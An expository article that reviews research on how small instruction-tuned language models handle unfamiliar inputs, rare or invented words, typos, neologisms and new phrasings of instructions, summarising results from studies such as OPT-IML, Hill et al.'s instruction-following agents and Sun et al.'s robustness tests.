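# How small instruction-tuned models fail on unfamiliar words, phrasings and tasks

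## New instructions and new inputs are different tests

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token in a text is. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of general text. A model with up to about 10 billion parameters is small by current standards. A pretrained model has a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In an example from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues' *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), a pretrained model may continue "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake".

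Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can consist of just inputs and correct outputs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, explains that instruction tuning is fine-tuning that adds a written description of the task to each example. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues set out the hope that a model trained to perform many described tasks will learn to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks it wasn't trained on. Pretrained models could already do some of this from a prompt alone, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit training on instructions and responses made it far more reliable. How reliable it is depends a good deal on what counts as new.

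### Notation

Write *i* for the instruction, *x* for the input and *y* for the response. If *i* is "Is this film review positive? Answer yes or no.", then *x* is the review and *y* is "yes" or "no". Some examples have no separate input, because the instruction ("Name the capital of France") already holds everything; *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) uses the same three-part scheme and lets the input be empty. The model is then a conditional distribution p(*y* | *i*, *x*), and instruction tuning adjusts the parameters to make the average of

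−log p(*y* | *i*, *x*)

over the training examples as small as possible. This quantity is near zero when the model gives the correct response a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Since *y* is itself a series of tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per response token, each conditional on *i*, *x* and the response tokens before it. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, count only those response tokens in the loss and leave out the tokens of *i* and *x*. So the model gains from reading the instruction only where reading it helps to predict the response.

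New-input generalisation is correct behaviour when *i* appeared in training and *x* did not. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, call it instance-level generalisation and write it M(*x*) = *y*, where M is the model. The formula omits the instruction, which seems right, because if every training example carries the same *i*, the model can ignore it and still answer correctly. With a hundred training instructions, the model has to tell them apart, but it could do that by treating each one as an arbitrary label, without using the meaning of the words.

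Wei and colleagues tested something close to this on a 137-billion-parameter model. In one version, they replaced the tuning instructions with bare dataset names, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". These names are enough to tell the training tasks apart, but on kinds of task outside the tuning data, the model did substantially worse than one tuned on instructions written as ordinary sentences.

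The counterpart in Mishra and colleagues is task-level generalisation, which requires M(*i*, *x*) = *y* for tasks absent from training. But an instruction can differ from the tuning data in other ways too. Let the task be f, the mapping from inputs to correct outputs that *i* specifies.

- *New words:* *i* contains a word that the tuning instructions did not.
- *New phrasing:* *i* is a new string, but some training instruction asked for the same f.
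- *New task:* no training instruction asked for f.

The usual name for an instruction of any of these kinds is an out-of-distribution instruction.

### One review, four tests

Suppose the tuning data contain thousands of film reviews, each paired with the yes-or-no instruction above, along with some unrelated tasks. The model is then tested on a review it has never seen: "The acting is superb and I would see it again tomorrow, though the last half hour drags."

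| Test | Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New input | Is this film review positive? Answer yes or no. | yes |
| New word | Is this film review laudatory? Answer yes or no. | yes |
| New phrasing | If the film review below is positive, answer yes; if it is not, answer no. | yes |
| New task | What does the writer of this film review complain about? | the slow last half hour |

To pass the new-input test, the model has to link words like "superb" with the answer "yes", which it can learn from thousands of reviews. To answer the "laudatory" question by understanding it, the model has to know a fairly rare word and connect it with the judgement it learned to make when asked about "positive" reviews. The restructured request contains no rare words, so any difficulty comes from its sentence structure. Asking for the complaint calls for a different kind of answer, based on the part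 of the review that the classifier could safely ignore.

A model that gives a sentiment verdict on every film review, whatever the instruction, gets the top three rows of the table right. Only the complaint question, or a reversed question such as "Is this film review negative?", reveals the problem. Passing a synonym or paraphrase test therefore shows that the new wording did not hurt the model's performance, but not that the model took it into account. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of instruction tuning have mostly measured whether models can perform new tasks, and have less often tested whether a model can set aside a familiar task when an instruction requires it.

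### Where the borders blur

Replacing "positive" with the rarer synonym "laudatory" creates, strictly speaking, a new task, because the correct answers differ on some inputs. A lukewarm review that recommends the film is positive but hardly laudatory. A test set full of raves and pans would hide this difference. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the same problem with prompts that contain worked examples. "Country to capital" and "country to largest city" are different tasks, but they have the same answers for Japan and France and differ only for countries like the United States.

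Familiar words can also be used to request unfamiliar tasks. A speaker of Indian English may write "please revert with the numbers" to mean "please reply", while a model trained on a lot of program code associates "revert" with undoing a change. One user may use "bias" to mean a term in a regression, and another to mean unfairness. Tong and colleagues therefore define support by pairs of instruction and task. An instruction is unsupported for a task if the two never appeared together in pretraining, however often the words occurred elsewhere. This looks like the right definition, but it is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe which pairings a real pretrained model has learned.

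Research groups also disagree about when a different phrasing becomes a different task. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates (fixed wordings with slots for the input) for each dataset. For variety, they let up to three of the ten reverse the task, so a sentiment dataset also produced requests to write a film review. Iyer and colleagues reused those templates but removed the ones that changed the meaning, because they considered those a different task.

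The meaning of "unseen" varies just as much. Some earlier work counted a task as unseen if its dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues required every dataset of the same type to be missing, and when they tested inference between sentences, they also removed paraphrase detection from training because the two tasks are so similar. Mishra and colleagues tried several splits, including one that removes a whole category of task and one that removes every task made from the same source dataset. The same model could count as generalising under the loosest of these rules but not under the strictest.

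A request can be new to the tuning data but common in the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on poems and then gave it general requests, including some for recipes. The poetry-tuned model won about 23% of head-to-head comparisons against a properly instruction-tuned version of the same model, while the untuned model won 2.4%. Recipes were outside the poetry data, but the pretraining data, which covered a good part of the web, included them.

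Developers have since made this harder to determine by mixing instruction data into the later stages of pretraining, called mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a large collection of instruction data, in its mid-training pool. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens contains 5.0 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from another instruction set, Tulu 3. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that even around 1% of such data significantly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs afterwards. Even if a researcher keeps a task out of the tuning data, a base model of this kind may already have been trained on it, so it is safest to use "out of distribution" to describe only the task's relation to the tuning data.

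### How the scores come apart

The definitions would matter less if all these abilities rose and fell together. They don't, and the clearest demonstration comes from Iyer and colleagues at Meta. They merged eight existing collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories and measured generalisation at three levels:

- *Fully held out:* the whole category is absent from training. Word analogies and cause-and-effect questions were among these.
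- *Partially supervised:* the category is present but the test task is not, as when a model trains on some question-answering datasets and faces another.
- *Fully supervised:* the task is in training and only the instances are new. This is new-input generalisation.

To limit leakage, the researchers searched for overlapping text between training and test tasks and checked by hand about 14,000 task pairs whose overlap exceeded a low threshold.

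They then drew random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 training tasks. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and every set included the tasks for the fully supervised test. They tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a pretrained model, on each set. The table averages their reported category scores for prompts without worked examples. Most of the scores are Rouge-L, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap, in order, with a reference answer. A few are accuracy.

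| Level | 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 256 tasks | 1,024 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully held out | 34.4 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Partially supervised | 14.9 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Fully supervised | 44.0 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.9 |

The scores in the bottom row don't change because the supervised tasks were in the training set from the start, so adding other tasks taught the model little about them. A team that tested the 16-task model only on new inputs would have wrongly judged it about as good as the 1,024-task model.

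The gap appears even within a single category, question answering. With 16 training tasks, the model scored 86.8 on new instances of the question-answering task it had trained on and 15.3 on question-answering tasks it had not. With 1,024 training tasks, it scored 87.2 and 64.0. The test sets differ, and some of the remaining 23-point gap is probably due to difficulty or scoring. But difficulty can't explain the original 71-point gap, because most of it closed while the test questions stayed the same.

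The averages hide differences between tasks. Scores on cause-and-effect questions rose from 17.1 to 55.3, while those on multi-step reasoning, in the partially supervised group, fell from 4.5 to 2.7. A larger reservation is that the model has 30 billion parameters, about three times the upper limit for a small model. But the split does not seem to require a large model. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) describes tiny transformers, trained from scratch to rewrite strings, for which many examples of each rule could not make up for too few rules.

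Iyer's comparison still changes the instruction and the inputs together, so hard inputs could lower the score on a held-out task even if the instruction caused no difficulty. In *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept the input the same and changed only the instruction. They used sentences from relation extraction, the task of naming how two entities in a sentence are related. One sentence mentions Richard Gage, a member of the American Institute of Architects. With the instruction in its native form, the model has to choose the right code from a list that includes "per:employee_of" and "per:schools_attended". In the recast form, the same sentence comes with a multiple-choice question whose options are plain statements, such as that Gage is an employee of the institute.

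Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) recast relation extraction as question answering in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*. They had noticed that question answering makes up about 12–15% of the tasks in two big instruction collections, while tasks resembling relation extraction were under 0.5% of the 1,836 used to tune the Flan-T5 models. On their four datasets, the recasting raised the average F1 score of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 46.6 to 54.3. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

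Ni and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on both the question-answering and relation-extraction forms, with four phrasings of each instruction and 1,000 inputs per dataset. Averaged over the datasets, every model scored lower on relation extraction than on question answering, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored about 10 points lower. On the RETACRED dataset, the drop ranged from 2 points for Vicuna-7B to 24 for Alpaca-7B.

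The results are less consistent when broken down by dataset. Of the 24 comparisons, 18 favour the familiar task and 6 favour the unfamiliar one. Four of those six are on SemEval, where the four models involved score only 0.6 to 5.1 on the 19-option multiple-choice version, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The other two are harder to dismiss, because the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 3 to 4 points higher on the unfamiliar task on two datasets. Three of the four datasets are also versions of one original, so the 24 comparisons are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be.

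"Unseen" is a slight overstatement for Flan-T5 as well, because its tuning data included a handful of similar tasks. The recasting also changes more than familiarity. It turns cryptic codes into ordinary sentences and reduces the answer to a letter, and either change might help even a model that had never been trained on multiple-choice questions. Keeping the input fixed does show that the sentences themselves weren't the obstacle, since in most cases the same model did better on the same sentence under one instruction than under the other. Familiarity plausibly explains much, if not all, of that difference.

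Neither study separates a new phrasing from a new task very cleanly. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) comes closer. It takes agents that carry out written commands in a game world and tests them separately on paraphrased commands and on new goals. Two of the four agents tied for the largest drop in success rate on paraphrases. PPO-T+, which infers intermediate steps explicitly, fell from 0.45 on its training commands to 0.35 on paraphrases of them, and Dynalang fell from 0.15 to 0.05. On new goals, PPO-T+ had the highest success rate, at 0.28, and Dynalang had the lowest, at 0.10, while the other two agents scored 0.26 and 0.22. This weakly suggests that handling new phrasings and handling new goals are separate abilities, but there were only four agents, and the top three scores on new goals were within 0.06 of each other.

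## Unfamiliar words in an instruction

If a request to judge a film review says "laudatory" instead of "positive", it differs from the training request by only one word. The effect depends on how the model turns that word into numbers. A language model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, without direct access to the letters.

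### From letters to a meaning

The simplest scheme gives every word its own row in a table of vectors. If E is the table and k(*w*) is the row number of the word *w*, the model starts from

e(*w*) = E[k(*w*)].

Training updates a word's row in the embedding table only when the word appears in the training text, because otherwise the row does not affect the loss. A word that never appears keeps its random initial vector. Some systems instead map all such words to a single "unknown" row, so two unseen words such as "cup" and "locomotive" get the same vector.

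Most current models use a subword tokeniser, usually built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that are common in a sample of text. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues' *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". A typo can also split a common word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The pieces usually have well-trained vectors, but the model learned those vectors from other words, and "you" has nothing to do with age.

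The layers then have to rebuild the word from its pieces. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has an attention step that copies information between positions and a feed-forward step that transforms the vector at each position separately. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the process in Llama-2-7B. In the early layers, attention carries a faint signal from the word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the feed-forward step combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. The paper found the same split between attention and feed-forward steps in twelve models, always within the first 6–30% of the layers.

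Models handle some ways of splitting a word into tokens much better than others. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact word, including "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Their method compares each split word with its intact version, so it covers only words that also exist as a single token.

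Kaplan and colleagues measured how often Llama-2-7B rebuilds a word from its pieces. They split ordinary words at random and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the original word's vector. It did for more than 80% of words at the best layer, and for about 40% of words with typos. For words that always take several tokens, they tested whether the model could repeat the word from the last piece's vector alone. For 23% of those words, it could not do so with any layer's vector.

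A word can have its own token but lack a trained vector. Developers often build the tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training, and their vectors stay near the starting value or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used the vectors to find tokens that were probably under-trained, then prompted each model to repeat them. They confirmed 20 under-trained tokens among the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B, 556 among the 128,256 in Llama-3-8B, and 3,161 among the 256,000 in Gemma 2B. Many are fragments of code or usernames that few people would type in an ordinary instruction.

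*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a broader test. Models had to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its letters, and 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens failed at least one task. That overstates the problem for instructions, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it uses correctly. But some failures affect meaning. One model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. Replacing each faulty token with an equivalent series of ordinary tokens repaired 85% of them on average across ten models. A model can therefore handle a rare word better when the word is split into ordinary tokens than when it has its own poorly trained token.

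### A synonym, a typo and an invented word

Suppose an agent has learned to obey "Put the mug on the tray", and someone replaces "mug" with "cup", "mgu" or the invented word "dax".

| | Synonym: "cup" | Typo: "mgu" | Invented word: "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word table | Untrained or "unknown" row | Untrained or "unknown" row | Untrained or "unknown" row |
| Subword tokeniser | Usually one token with a good vector from pretraining | Pieces with vectors from other words | Pieces with vectors from other words |
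| What the layers must do | Connect "cup" with the behaviour learned for "mug" | Recover "mug" from the pieces and the context | Take a meaning from a definition or the context |
| Where it can break | Training tied the behaviour to "mug" alone | The pieces suggest another word, or none | No definition is available, or the pieces suggest a wrong one |

With a whole-word table, all three fail for the same reason. With subwords and pretraining, the cases differ. The synonym should be the easiest, because general text uses "cup" and "mug" in similar ways, which gives them similar vectors. The typo has a correct reading that the model has to find. "Dax" has no meaning to recover, so a model that answers confidently without a definition is guessing.

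### Nineteen words in training, 180 in the test

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind ran the cleanest controlled test of unfamiliar words. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, they trained agents by trial and error in a simulated 3D room. In each episode, they placed three movable objects, a bed and a tray at random and gave the agent a command from one template, such as "Put a train on the bed". The agent earned a reward only for putting the right object on the right piece of furniture. The training commands contained 19 different words in total.

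The researchers then tested the agents on commands with a synonym for the object ("locomotive"), for the destination ("bunk"), or for both. They also collected commands from people who had looked at a scene and typed what they would ask someone to do. These commands contained 180 different words and many mistakes, such as "Keep the cup in atub". Each score below is a success rate over 1,000 episodes. An agent that put a random object in one of the two places at random would score 0.17.

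| How the agent encodes language | Template | Object synonym | Destination synonym | Both synonyms | Human commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subword vectors, averaged | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Whole words, transformer | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Whole words, transformer, typo noise | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Subwords, transformer | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
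| Subwords, transformer, typo noise | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Pretrained word vectors, transformer | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typo noise | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

BERT is a pretrained text encoder with about 110 million parameters. The researchers left its weights unchanged. Cross-modal attention is an extra trained layer that passes information between the words and the parts of the image.

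Scenes almost never repeat, so the template column measures new-input generalisation, on which every agent is nearly perfect. Two new nouns cut the whole-word transformer's score from 0.99 to 0.03. That is well below random putting, which suggests that an untrained vector does more harm than leaving the word out would. In the destination column, the object's name was familiar and there were only two destinations, so an agent that fetched the right object and chose a destination at random would score about 0.5. The whole-word agent scored 0.09, so here too the unfamiliar word seems to have disrupted its handling of the entire command.

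Splitting words into pieces did little by itself to help with synonyms. "Locomotive", for example, shares no useful piece with "train". Moving from whole words to subwords raised the score from 0.03 to 0.10 when both words were replaced with synonyms, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.30 when only the object was replaced. On human commands, which include misspellings and run-together words, subwords raised the score from 0.36 to 0.42.

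Typo noise gives each letter in the training commands a 1% chance of being replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. It helped every kind of agent with human commands, especially the one using BERT with cross-modal attention, which rose from 0.43 to 0.70. That agent also rose from 0.47 to 0.70 on the double synonyms, which contain no typos. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the noise preventing the extra trained layer from overfitting to the template's exact wording.

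Pretrained word vectors brought a larger gain on synonyms. These vectors come from BERT's input table, so each token has the same vector whatever its neighbours are. They raised the score on double synonyms from 0.10 to 0.36. Running the whole of BERT, which adjusts each word's vector to the rest of the sentence, raised it to 0.57, although that agent also combined the words differently. Among agents that average the vectors, replacing random vectors with BERT raised the score from 0.15 to 0.57. This is the fairest single comparison because the rest of the agent is identical.

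Without typo noise, none of the BERT agents in the table did better on the human commands than the agent with plain word vectors. A subword agent trained with typo noise but no pretraining scored 0.56, higher than any of these. So BERT's knowledge of synonyms was not enough for real typed commands until training had also prepared the agent for mistakes. With BERT and typo noise together, the agent scored 0.70, about the same as the 0.69 scored by five new human players following similar commands. Some commands were ambiguous or named the wrong object, so there was probably little room for improvement.

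The 1,000 episodes in the synonym tests reuse about a dozen object synonyms and only two destination nouns, so the tests cover less vocabulary than the number of episodes suggests. Some of the synonyms are also loose, such as "piano" for a keyboard. Modest differences in the destination column could be due to a single word.

A second task, with 80 object names, supports the main result. The agent had to find the named one of two objects, so guessing would score 0.50. On synonyms, the whole-word transformer scored 0.58 and averaged BERT scored 0.77. This test is less clean than the main one because some of the synonyms were also training words for other objects: "cup" replaced "mug" and "mug" replaced "cup".

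### Typos in language models

An instruction-tuned language model has read so much text that an ordinary synonym is seldom new to it. Typos are a more realistic problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, checked 500 real inputs to a chatbot and found typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant content in more than 40%. In their tests on exam questions, errors typical of scanned text did more damage than speech-recognition errors at a similar rate. They point out that scanning errors corrupt the spelling and so break up the tokens, while speech recognition usually outputs real words.

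In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by changing one character in 10% of the words of a prompt. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70% correct to 52% when the wrong character was a neighbouring key, and to 42% when two adjacent letters were swapped. Adding fillers like "um" made the prompt longer but did no harm. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the same model dropped by only 8 to 11 points. Averaged over four tasks, swapped letters lowered scores by about 17 points for Qwen3.5-9B and about 5 for the larger GPT-5.4.

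Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to broken-up tokens. The harmless fillers rule out prompt length as the main cause, but the most direct test of the token explanation is less convincing. On 500 maths problems, prompts with keyboard errors scored 2 points (ten problems) lower than equally long prompts with neutral padding, while prompts with swapped letters scored 2 points higher. Better support comes from repairing the model's internal state. Restoring the original token vectors together with the original attention pattern recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring the attention pattern alone made performance worse, presumably because the model then attended to the right positions but the token vectors there were still wrong.

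In these experiments the typos can fall anywhere in the question, in either the instruction or the input. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) keeps them out of the instruction to avoid altering the task. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) corrupted only the instructions in the tuning data, using six kinds of noise, including misspellings.

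Tuning on noisy instructions helped only slightly. After tuning on clean instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3 on the clean version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 68.9 on the fully corrupted version. Tuning only on noisy instructions raised the corrupted score to 69.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was half a point. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, Qwen scored about 4 points higher after noisy tuning than after clean tuning, but this only matched its score before any tuning. Typo noise helped Hill's agents much more. One likely reason for the difference is that pretraining text already contains many typos. Another is that the MMLU prompts included five worked examples, so a model could work out the task even if the instruction was garbled.

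### New words, and old words with new meanings

A small model can handle the grammar of a word without knowing what it means. In *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) asked five models questions such as "If I asked you to day it, do I want you to day it?", using misplaced words (such as nouns used as verbs) and invented words like "theord". When Mistral 7B answered yes or no, it was 1 point less accurate on misplaced words than on ordinary ones, the same gap as GPT-4's. If failures to answer count as errors, Mistral's gap grows to 7 points. Across the five models, invented words were about as hard as misplaced ones. These questions can be answered without knowing what "to day" means, but an agent told to "day" something would need to know.

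Knowing the meaning of recent words is much harder. For *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020–2023. When they replaced one new word in a sentence with a common word that also fitted, the share of correct Chinese translations rose from 34–47% to 67–73% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial systems. Open models showed a similar trend. Size helped moderately, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models beat the 7-billion ones by about 10 points at choosing the missing word in a passage and by 6 points at writing definitions.

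The results by type of word suggest that the tokeniser is not the only cause of failure. Words for new concepts, like "long covid", split into the shortest pieces, yet models defined and translated these best. Blends like "doomscrolling" split into longer, more familiar pieces, but models did worse on them, partly because many of the blends are very rare. Models did worst at defining and translating old words with new senses, such as "ice" for a petrol car parked in an electric-car charging spot. The tokens were familiar, but models tended to give the usual meaning. A familiar word used in a new sense may therefore be riskier in an instruction than an obviously strange word.

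The most recent evidence on models under 10 billion parameters comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which dated 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models separately on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. The right-hand column averages the published scores of the six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task (% correct, before / after cutoff) | 13 proprietary models | Six models of 7–9 billion |
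|---|---|---|
| Define the word | 34.7 / 11.1 | 11.7 / 1.3 |
| Define it, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7 / 31.2 | 30.0 / 15.1 |
| Say how the word was formed | 53.9 / 48.5 | 24.4 / 26.3 |
| Say how it was formed, given a definition | 57.2 / 59.3 | 23.6 / 30.6 |

The small models could define almost none of the words that appeared after their training. Given one example sentence, they did much better but still failed to define about 85% of those words correctly. Weak Korean, rather than small size, probably explains part of this failure, since two models from the Korean company LG defined older words better than the four Chinese Qwen models did.

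Supplying a definition helped the small models less than the proprietary ones. It raised the small models' scores on identifying how a word was formed by about 4 points for words from after the cutoff, and lowered them by 1 point for older words. Without a definition, these models scored not far above chance on the six-option task. The task also requires linguistic analysis, so a model might fail it and still use the word correctly.

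*WinoDict* (2022) tests something closer to following an instruction. Its prompts give the meaning of an invented word, then ask a question that depends on it. Models did better when given a synonym than a definition, plausibly because they only had to substitute one word for another. They did worse when an existing word was given a new meaning than when the word was invented, which fits the trouble with "ice". These results suggest that instructions for a small model should explain an unusual term with a common synonym where one exists, and avoid redefining everyday words. However, none of these studies has tested that advice on small instruction-tuned models.

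Research on unfamiliar wording is expanding to more languages and dialects faster than it is expanding to instructions. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests Chinese neologisms, and *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites earlier work that found consistent losses on five under-represented English dialects across 12 datasets, with the dialect in the inputs. There is little evidence on dialect or professional jargon in the instruction, and no good estimate of how often a 7-billion-parameter model would misread a request to "revert with the numbers".

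## Unseen phrasings of a known task

An instruction can use only common, correctly spelled words and still differ from every instruction in the tuning data. One example is "If the film review below is positive, answer yes; if it is not, answer no." Most users don't know how the developer worded the training instructions, so most of what they type is a new phrasing.

### 319 new instructions

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared new phrasings with phrasings from training. They asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write the instructions they would give an instruction-tuned model for tasks from two benchmarks, and collected 319 instructions. They also searched the tuning data of three model families for instructions that suited the same types of task. Each model then answered the same questions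 with both sets of instructions, without worked examples in the prompt.

The model families were Flan-T5, Alpaca (a tuned version of Meta's Llama) and T0, trained on a collection of templates called P3. The questions came from the 57 subjects of MMLU and 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when the students' instructions replaced the ones from its training.

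| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench question answering | BIG-bench yes-or-no | BIG-bench multi-class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

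Every model did worse on average, but the losses are very uneven. Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on multi-class tasks, where the model picks one of several categories. T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes-or-no tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. (The paper's text gives the larger Flan-T5's loss as 6.9 points and the average loss as over five. Its table of results supports 2.2 and about 3.8.)

The loss also depends on which new wording a user chooses. On multi-class tasks, the smaller Flan-T5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across training instructions and 5.4 across new ones. Some of the students' instructions probably didn't lower scores at all, while others probably lowered them by ten points or more.

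The comparison is weakened because the two sets of instructions differ in more than familiarity. The training instructions were general enough to fit any task of a given type, but the students wrote each BIG-bench instruction for a single task. For MMLU, the students' instructions were general too, and the scores of four of the five models changed by less than a point. Some BIG-bench tasks may also have been new to the models, so the task could have been unfamiliar as well as the phrasing.

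Summarisation is a clearer example of a known task, because Flan-T5's tuning data included news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Sun and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-2 score on those articles fell from 41.5 to 32.3 when it was given new instructions. On XSum, another set of news articles, the score fell only from 36.1 to 35.7. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a new phrasing that produced a longer or differently styled summary would lower the score even if the summary was just as good.

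Sun and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests on Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate, but the accuracy gap between instructions seen in training and new ones did not shrink.

### Familiar but wrong

In the study, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored higher on average over seven BIG-bench datasets when given familiar instructions for the wrong task than when given new instructions for the right one. In one of the datasets, the model has to identify the language of a sentence. A correct new instruction was to select the language from the choices given. An incorrect familiar one, taken from the tuning data, was to name the category that four words belong to.

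The incorrect instructions still specified the right form of answer, such as a choice from a list, and many of the tasks would have been fairly obvious from the input and its options. The familiar wording may therefore have helped the model produce an answer in the right format, while the model worked out what to answer from the input. If so, it was partly ignoring the instruction rather than misunderstanding it.

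Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal vectors, taken at the second-to-last layer just before the model produced its first answer token. For each new instruction, they measured the distance to the nearest vector from a training instruction. The average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where the model lost 0.5 points, and 37.9 on BIG-bench question answering, where it lost 3.4. Yes-or-no and multi-class tasks fell between these in both distance and points lost.

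That pattern is based on four averages. In a finer-grained plot, Sun and colleagues found that each extra unit of distance was associated with about 0.2% more loss, though the trend could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). The direction of cause is also unclear, because a vector this close to the output probably reflects the answer the model is about to give, so any change of answer would move it. Sun and colleagues still thought the link promising enough to build a training method on it.

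### When examples replace the instruction

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how much worked examples in the prompt protect a model from a bad instruction. They used T5 models of 3 and 11 billion parameters trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks, each defined in a short paragraph. On tasks kept out of training, they altered the definition in various ways and ran each version with and without two worked examples. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over five categories of task: answerability, cause and effect, dialogue acts, word analogy and textual entailment.

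| Definition in the prompt | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| Sentences in a different order | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| Five to ten words replaced | 36.5 | 51.0 |
| Very common words removed | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| All words shuffled | 11.0 | 49.5 |
| Definition of another task | 2.2 | 39.9 |

Most of these changes damage the meaning, so a lower score does not always mean the model made a mistake. Reordering the sentences mostly preserves the meaning, and it lowered the score by only 1.5 points. A model given another task's definition should stop giving the original task's answers, and it did when it had no examples. But with two examples and the wrong definition, it scored 39.9, about the same as with the correct definition and no examples. The examples were enough to show the model what to do, even when the definition contradicted them.

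This result differs from Flan-T5's good scores on incorrect familiar instructions, probably because the researchers chose the incorrect instructions differently. Sun and colleagues kept the answer format the same, while Gu and colleagues picked another task at random. A model that followed the random task's definition would often have given the wrong kind of answer, which could not be an exact match.

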